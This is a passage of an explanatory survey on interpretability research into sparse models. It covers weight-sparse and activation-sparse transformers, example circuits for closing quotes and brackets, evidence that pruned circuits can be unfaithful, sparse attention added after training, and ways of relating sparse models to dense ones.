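The smallest circuit that reproduces the right answer may consist largely of components that the model uses for nearly everything. When only 0.1 per cent of the edges were kept, most of them were in the earlier layers, and the subgraphs for two random texts shared about half of the components found in either. In one 14-billion-parameter model, a fifth of the components accounted for 80 per cent of the edges across all the texts. Researchers usually leave these shared components out of their diagrams, either by keeping them intact during the test or by choosing a metric in which their effects cancel.

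## Models trained to have small circuits

The methods described so far look for better units in which to describe an already trained model. Researchers can also change the training so that the model's own neurons and connections are simple enough to draw. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* by forcing most of a model's weights to be zero. They object that circuits of learned features hide complex, partly understood computations, so diagrams of those circuits may reflect the researchers' choice of units as well as the model.

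### Forcing most weights to zero

A weight-sparse transformer has almost the same design as GPT-2, but most of its weights are zero, so each neuron reads from and writes to only a few coordinates of the residual stream. After every training step, Gao and colleagues keep the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They start with all the weights in use and keep fewer and fewer over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

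All the models were trained on Python code. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations, such as a single or a double quote at the end of a string. For each task they trained a mask that removes as many nodes as possible while keeping the average loss at 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86 per cent. Each node is one neuron, one coordinate of an attention head's queries, keys or values, or one coordinate of the residual stream that a layer reads or writes. Each edge is a single nonzero weight.

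Gao and colleagues replaced each removed node's activation with its mean over the training text. Patching from paired prompts would have missed part of some circuits. In one task, for example, the model has to track whether a variable is a set or a string. Both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so patching would miss the part of the circuit that copies the name.

They then compared a sparse model with a dense one that predicts Python about equally well. Averaged over the tasks, the sparse model's circuits were about one sixteenth the size of the dense model's at any given task loss. The sparse circuits also did well on the complement test.

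### How a sparse model closes a string

The complete diagram for the quote task has 12 nodes and 9 edges. The circuit works like this:

1. At the opening quote, the first MLP layer writes two numbers to the residual stream. One is positive for both kinds of quote. The other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
2. A head in layer 10 uses the first number as its key and the second as its value.
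3. At the last token, the head's query is a constant positive number, so the head attends to the opening quote, where the key is high.
4. The head copies the value to the last token. A positive value makes the model close the string with a double quote, and a negative value makes it use a single one.

Suppose the query is 1, and the key is 5 at the opening quote and 0 at nine other tokens. The head's attention weight on the quote is then e⁵/(e⁵ + 9), or 0.94. If the value is 2 for a double quote, −2 for a single quote and 0 elsewhere, the head writes about 1.9 or −1.9.

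The two neurons, the key and the value have 41 edges to the rest of the model, and this circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues think a researcher might find the circuit without knowing the task in advance because there are so few edges. Only some of the nodes have the same role across all the training text.

A second circuit, which determines whether a list should end with one closing bracket or two, can be used to predict some of the model's mistakes. One head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give only 0.05, less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10. The model should therefore mistake long nested lists for flat ones, and it did, even without any pruning. Gao and colleagues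 could also make it close a flat list twice by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before the list.

The bracket diagram leaves out more than the quote diagram. Its six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the model, and Gao and colleagues omitted another 59 attention channels and neurons with 1,217 edges. They interpreted only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day of work. For the other tasks, the evidence is mostly that the circuits are small.

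### What the sparsity costs

When Gao and colleagues removed more weights from a model of fixed size, its circuits became smaller but its predictions got worse. Widening the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved both, because there were more possible connections and each neuron used fewer of them. But Gao and colleagues struggled to keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, still lists this as a problem.

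A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as a dense model of similar capability. This is partly because GPUs are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't form such blocks. An H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second on its block-multiplying units but only about 60 trillion on everything else. Better software could narrow the gap between sparse and dense models, but Gao and colleagues don't expect it to close, and they say sparse models are unlikely ever to reach frontier capabilities. In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao says that having to train a new model is a downside, but the team accepts it because the resulting circuits are so clean.

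Limiting the number of active neurons may have smaller drawbacks than limiting the weights. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained five-layer models on simple children's stories. Each MLP layer in their main model has 8,192 neurons, but only the 8 most active at each token can contribute to the output. A language model described a sample of neurons and used the descriptions to predict whether each neuron would be active on new text. Its predictions were right 87 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for neurons in a dense model with the same loss and 50 per cent for guessing.

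The sparse model needed eight times as many MLP neurons as the dense one to reach that loss. Across 35 models, Korznikov and colleagues found that the loss roughly followed

loss = 1.696 · M^(−0.038) · K^(−0.015)

where M is the number of neurons per residual stream dimension and K is the number that can be active. Cutting K from 64 to 8 therefore requires layers about 2.3 times as wide to keep the loss the same. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that this could make large interpretable models affordable, but they haven't trained one.

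Their circuits are small too. For 14 of 15 prompts, a circuit of 50 neurons or fewer reproduced at least 95 per cent of the probability of the model's answer, and the median was 12 neurons. But each circuit covers only one prompt, and the count includes only MLP neurons, as in Arora and colleagues' circuits for ordinary models.

This model's true units are known, so it also allows a rare test of feature-learning methods. Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE and a transcoder on one layer, giving each as many features as the layer has neurons. The average cosine similarity between a neuron's output vector and the closest learned feature was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the SAE. Neither recovered the neurons exactly, even though the layer has the sparse structure that both methods assume.

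### Pruned circuits that the model doesn't use

Gao and colleagues' learned masks carry the same risk as subnetwork probing, which could improve its score even on scrambled networks. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained weight-sparse models on simple stories and confirmed that their circuits are usually smaller than those of dense models. Drori then tried to find a circuit for a nonsense task, continuing a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. Pruning produced a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with more than 95 per cent accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for the real task of choosing "he" or "she".

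Some circuits for real tasks were misleading too. In one model, a head attended from the last token to the name, but in the pruned version it attended equally to every token. The circuit worked only because the remaining value channels barely activated on anything except names. Pruning also changed the meaning of other nodes, including one that responded to male names in the full model and to female names in the circuit.

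Another test used sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the right continuation is "him". Drori pruned the model using only sentences with one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. Only the first rule works when both names have the same gender. On such sentences, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81 per cent, but many of the 77 successful pruning runs produced circuits that almost always chose the wrong pronoun.

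Drori used zero ablation because it gave smaller circuits. Mean ablation might have given more faithful ones, but the pronoun task would then have needed around 100 nodes. The experiments therefore don't show that the quote circuit is wrong, and Gao and colleagues also checked their descriptions of its nodes by patching. But the experiments do show that circuit size and task loss aren't enough to judge a circuit. Drori blames the pruning method and says the results tell us little about whether weight-sparse training itself is promising.

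Evidence that avoids pruning comes from Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*. They removed one weight at a time, found the text where this changed the model's predictions most, and had a language model write a rule for when the weight matters. To test a rule, they removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applies and calculated

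recovery = 1 − (remaining loss increase) / (loss increase with the weight removed everywhere)

Suppose removing the weight raises the loss by 0.0010, and restoring it only where the rule applies reduces this increase to 0.0001. The recovery is then 0.9. A rule passes if it covers no more than half of the text and the recovery is at least 0.75 when the weight is restored only where the rule applies, but at most 0.25 when it is restored only where the rule doesn't apply.

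After repeated tests on new text, 15 per cent of the nonzero MLP weights sampled from Gao and colleagues' model had a reliable rule for when they matter, as did 9.6 per cent in a sparse model of Drori's. One weight in the Python model, for example, matters at the words "import" and "from". The figures were 1.5 per cent for a dense version of Drori's model and 0.4 per cent for Pythia-70M. Even in the sparse models, most nonzero weights had no reliable rule. The rules mostly depend on one to three neighbouring tokens, so they would miss weights with more abstract roles, and they don't describe what a weight computes.

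### Making attention sparse after training

Starting from an existing model takes much less compute than training one from scratch. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, first released in December 2025, describes a method that leaves the model's weights dense but removes most of the connections between tokens. It gives each attention weight a gate, which is open with probability σ(qᵢ · kⱼ). Here qᵢ is the query at token i, kⱼ is the key at token j, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A closed gate sets the attention weight to exactly zero.

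Training minimises

Σ σ(qᵢ · kⱼ) + λ (loss − τ)

The sum is the expected number of open gates across all heads, and τ is the highest loss the researchers will accept. A pair with a product of −4 has an open gate about 2 per cent of the time, so it adds about 0.02 to the sum. The factor λ rises when the loss is above τ and falls when it is below, so the method keeps removing connections until the loss reaches τ.

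| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Length of training texts (tokens) | 64 | 512 |
| Attention connections left | 0.22% | 0.44% |
| Loss before | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Target loss | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Training time on one H100 | 7 days | 14 days |

Both models ended within 0.01 of their target loss. A loss increase of 0.04 lowers the probability of the correct token by about 4 per cent on average. OLMo-7B's benchmark results also stayed close to the original's. In the sparse GPT-2, a head has far fewer than one connection per token, so a typical head has no connections at most positions.

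The researchers measured head circuits by ranking heads and keeping the smallest set that preserves 90 per cent of the model's preference for the right answer. When GPT-2 had to continue a repeated string of letters, this set shrank from 61 heads to 9. Across four other tests, including IOI in both models, the circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges. The diagrams are therefore much simpler, but the remaining heads may still have several roles.

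The researchers also trained cross-layer transcoders for the dense and sparse versions of GPT-2 and examined ten pruned attribution graphs. To account for 90 per cent of an average edge, the sparse model needed 3.4 times fewer heads than the dense one and 16.1 times fewer pairs of tokens within heads. Tracing these contributions took minutes per graph instead of hours, because a closed gate contributes exactly zero. On "The opposite of 'large' is", the connections that carried most of the signal all ran directly from "large" to the last token. QK attribution then linked their keys to features for "opposite" and "large". Having fewer heads and token pairs makes each edge easier to explain but doesn't reduce the number of feature nodes, and the graph for this prompt still had 82 features after pruning.

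### From sparse models to dense ones

The main objection to this research is that circuits found in a weight-sparse model explain only that model. Frontier models are dense and far larger, and they may do even simple tasks differently. In a comment on leogao's 2025 announcement of *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to something like a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that complex behaviours in capable models would have extremely large circuits, which researchers might need automated tools to interpret.

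Researchers who train sparse models hope that these share circuit patterns with dense models, so that studying the sparse ones would show what to look for in the dense ones. There is some evidence for this. Sparse models and dense models of similar capability both make mistakes on long nested lists, and sparse and dense models tend to predict the same tokens poorly. But these are similarities in behaviour, and a dense model could fail on long lists for a different reason.

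A more direct reply is to train the sparse model together with a particular dense one. Gao and colleagues connect the two before every attention and MLP layer with bridges, small networks that translate the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back. Training rewards accurate translation. It also rewards combined models, which run the first part of one model and the rest of the other, for matching the dense model's predictions.

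They tested this on a pair of four-layer models. In the sparse model, they took a channel that represents the type of quote and calculated how it would change if a double-quoted string were single-quoted. When they translated this change through the bridge and applied it to the dense model, the probability of a closing single quote rose steeply. In a similar experiment, they tried to make the dense model treat a line with "return True" as if it began with "while" and should therefore end in a colon. This made the colon more likely, but the effect was weaker.

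The experiments show that the bridge can find a direction in the dense model that influences the answer, but not that the dense model computes the answer with the same steps as the sparse model, so the problem of mechanistic faithfulness remains. Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary. They also propose building a series of sparse models up to the capability of GPT-3, and training bridged models on narrow but important subjects such as deception or refusal, which would take fewer resources than explaining a whole frontier model.

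This problem is milder for sparse attention, because the sparse model starts as a copy of the dense one. On IOI and the year task, the two versions of GPT-2 still shared only 40 to 50 per cent of their most important heads. For individual attention connections, the overlap was 5 to 10 per cent, compared with 2 to 5 per cent for randomly matched heads. The researchers expected the low overlap, since they aimed to reorganise the computation into something simpler. A circuit from the sparse version is therefore a poor guide to the original. The sparse version could instead be used in place of the original, as long as it performs well enough.

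Korznikov and colleagues also studied the reverse relationship by training a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of their sparse layers. Each sparse neuron was associated mainly with about 20 dense neurons, while each dense neuron mixed about 150 sparse ones. One dense neuron combined body parts, verbs after "they" and expressions of time. This is how polysemantic neurons should look if a dense model is a compressed version of a larger sparse one. But because this layer was trained to copy a sparse one, the experiment can't establish that ordinary dense models are like this.

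A newer approach gives a dense model sparse weights without retraining it from scratch. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) approximates a weight matrix W as the product of two sparse matrices, A and B. The units between A and B become the nodes, and each reads from and writes to only a few coordinates. Compared with transcoders that preserved the model's predictions equally well, this method generally needed fewer edges to reach the same scores when the researchers kept or ablated the circuit, and it used less than 1 per cent of the training data.

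Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small, but then had to fine-tune the nonzero values. In the much larger Qwen3.5-27B, they replaced only one matrix. They mainly measured how accurate the replacements were and how large the circuits were, so it is less clear how easily a person could label the units.
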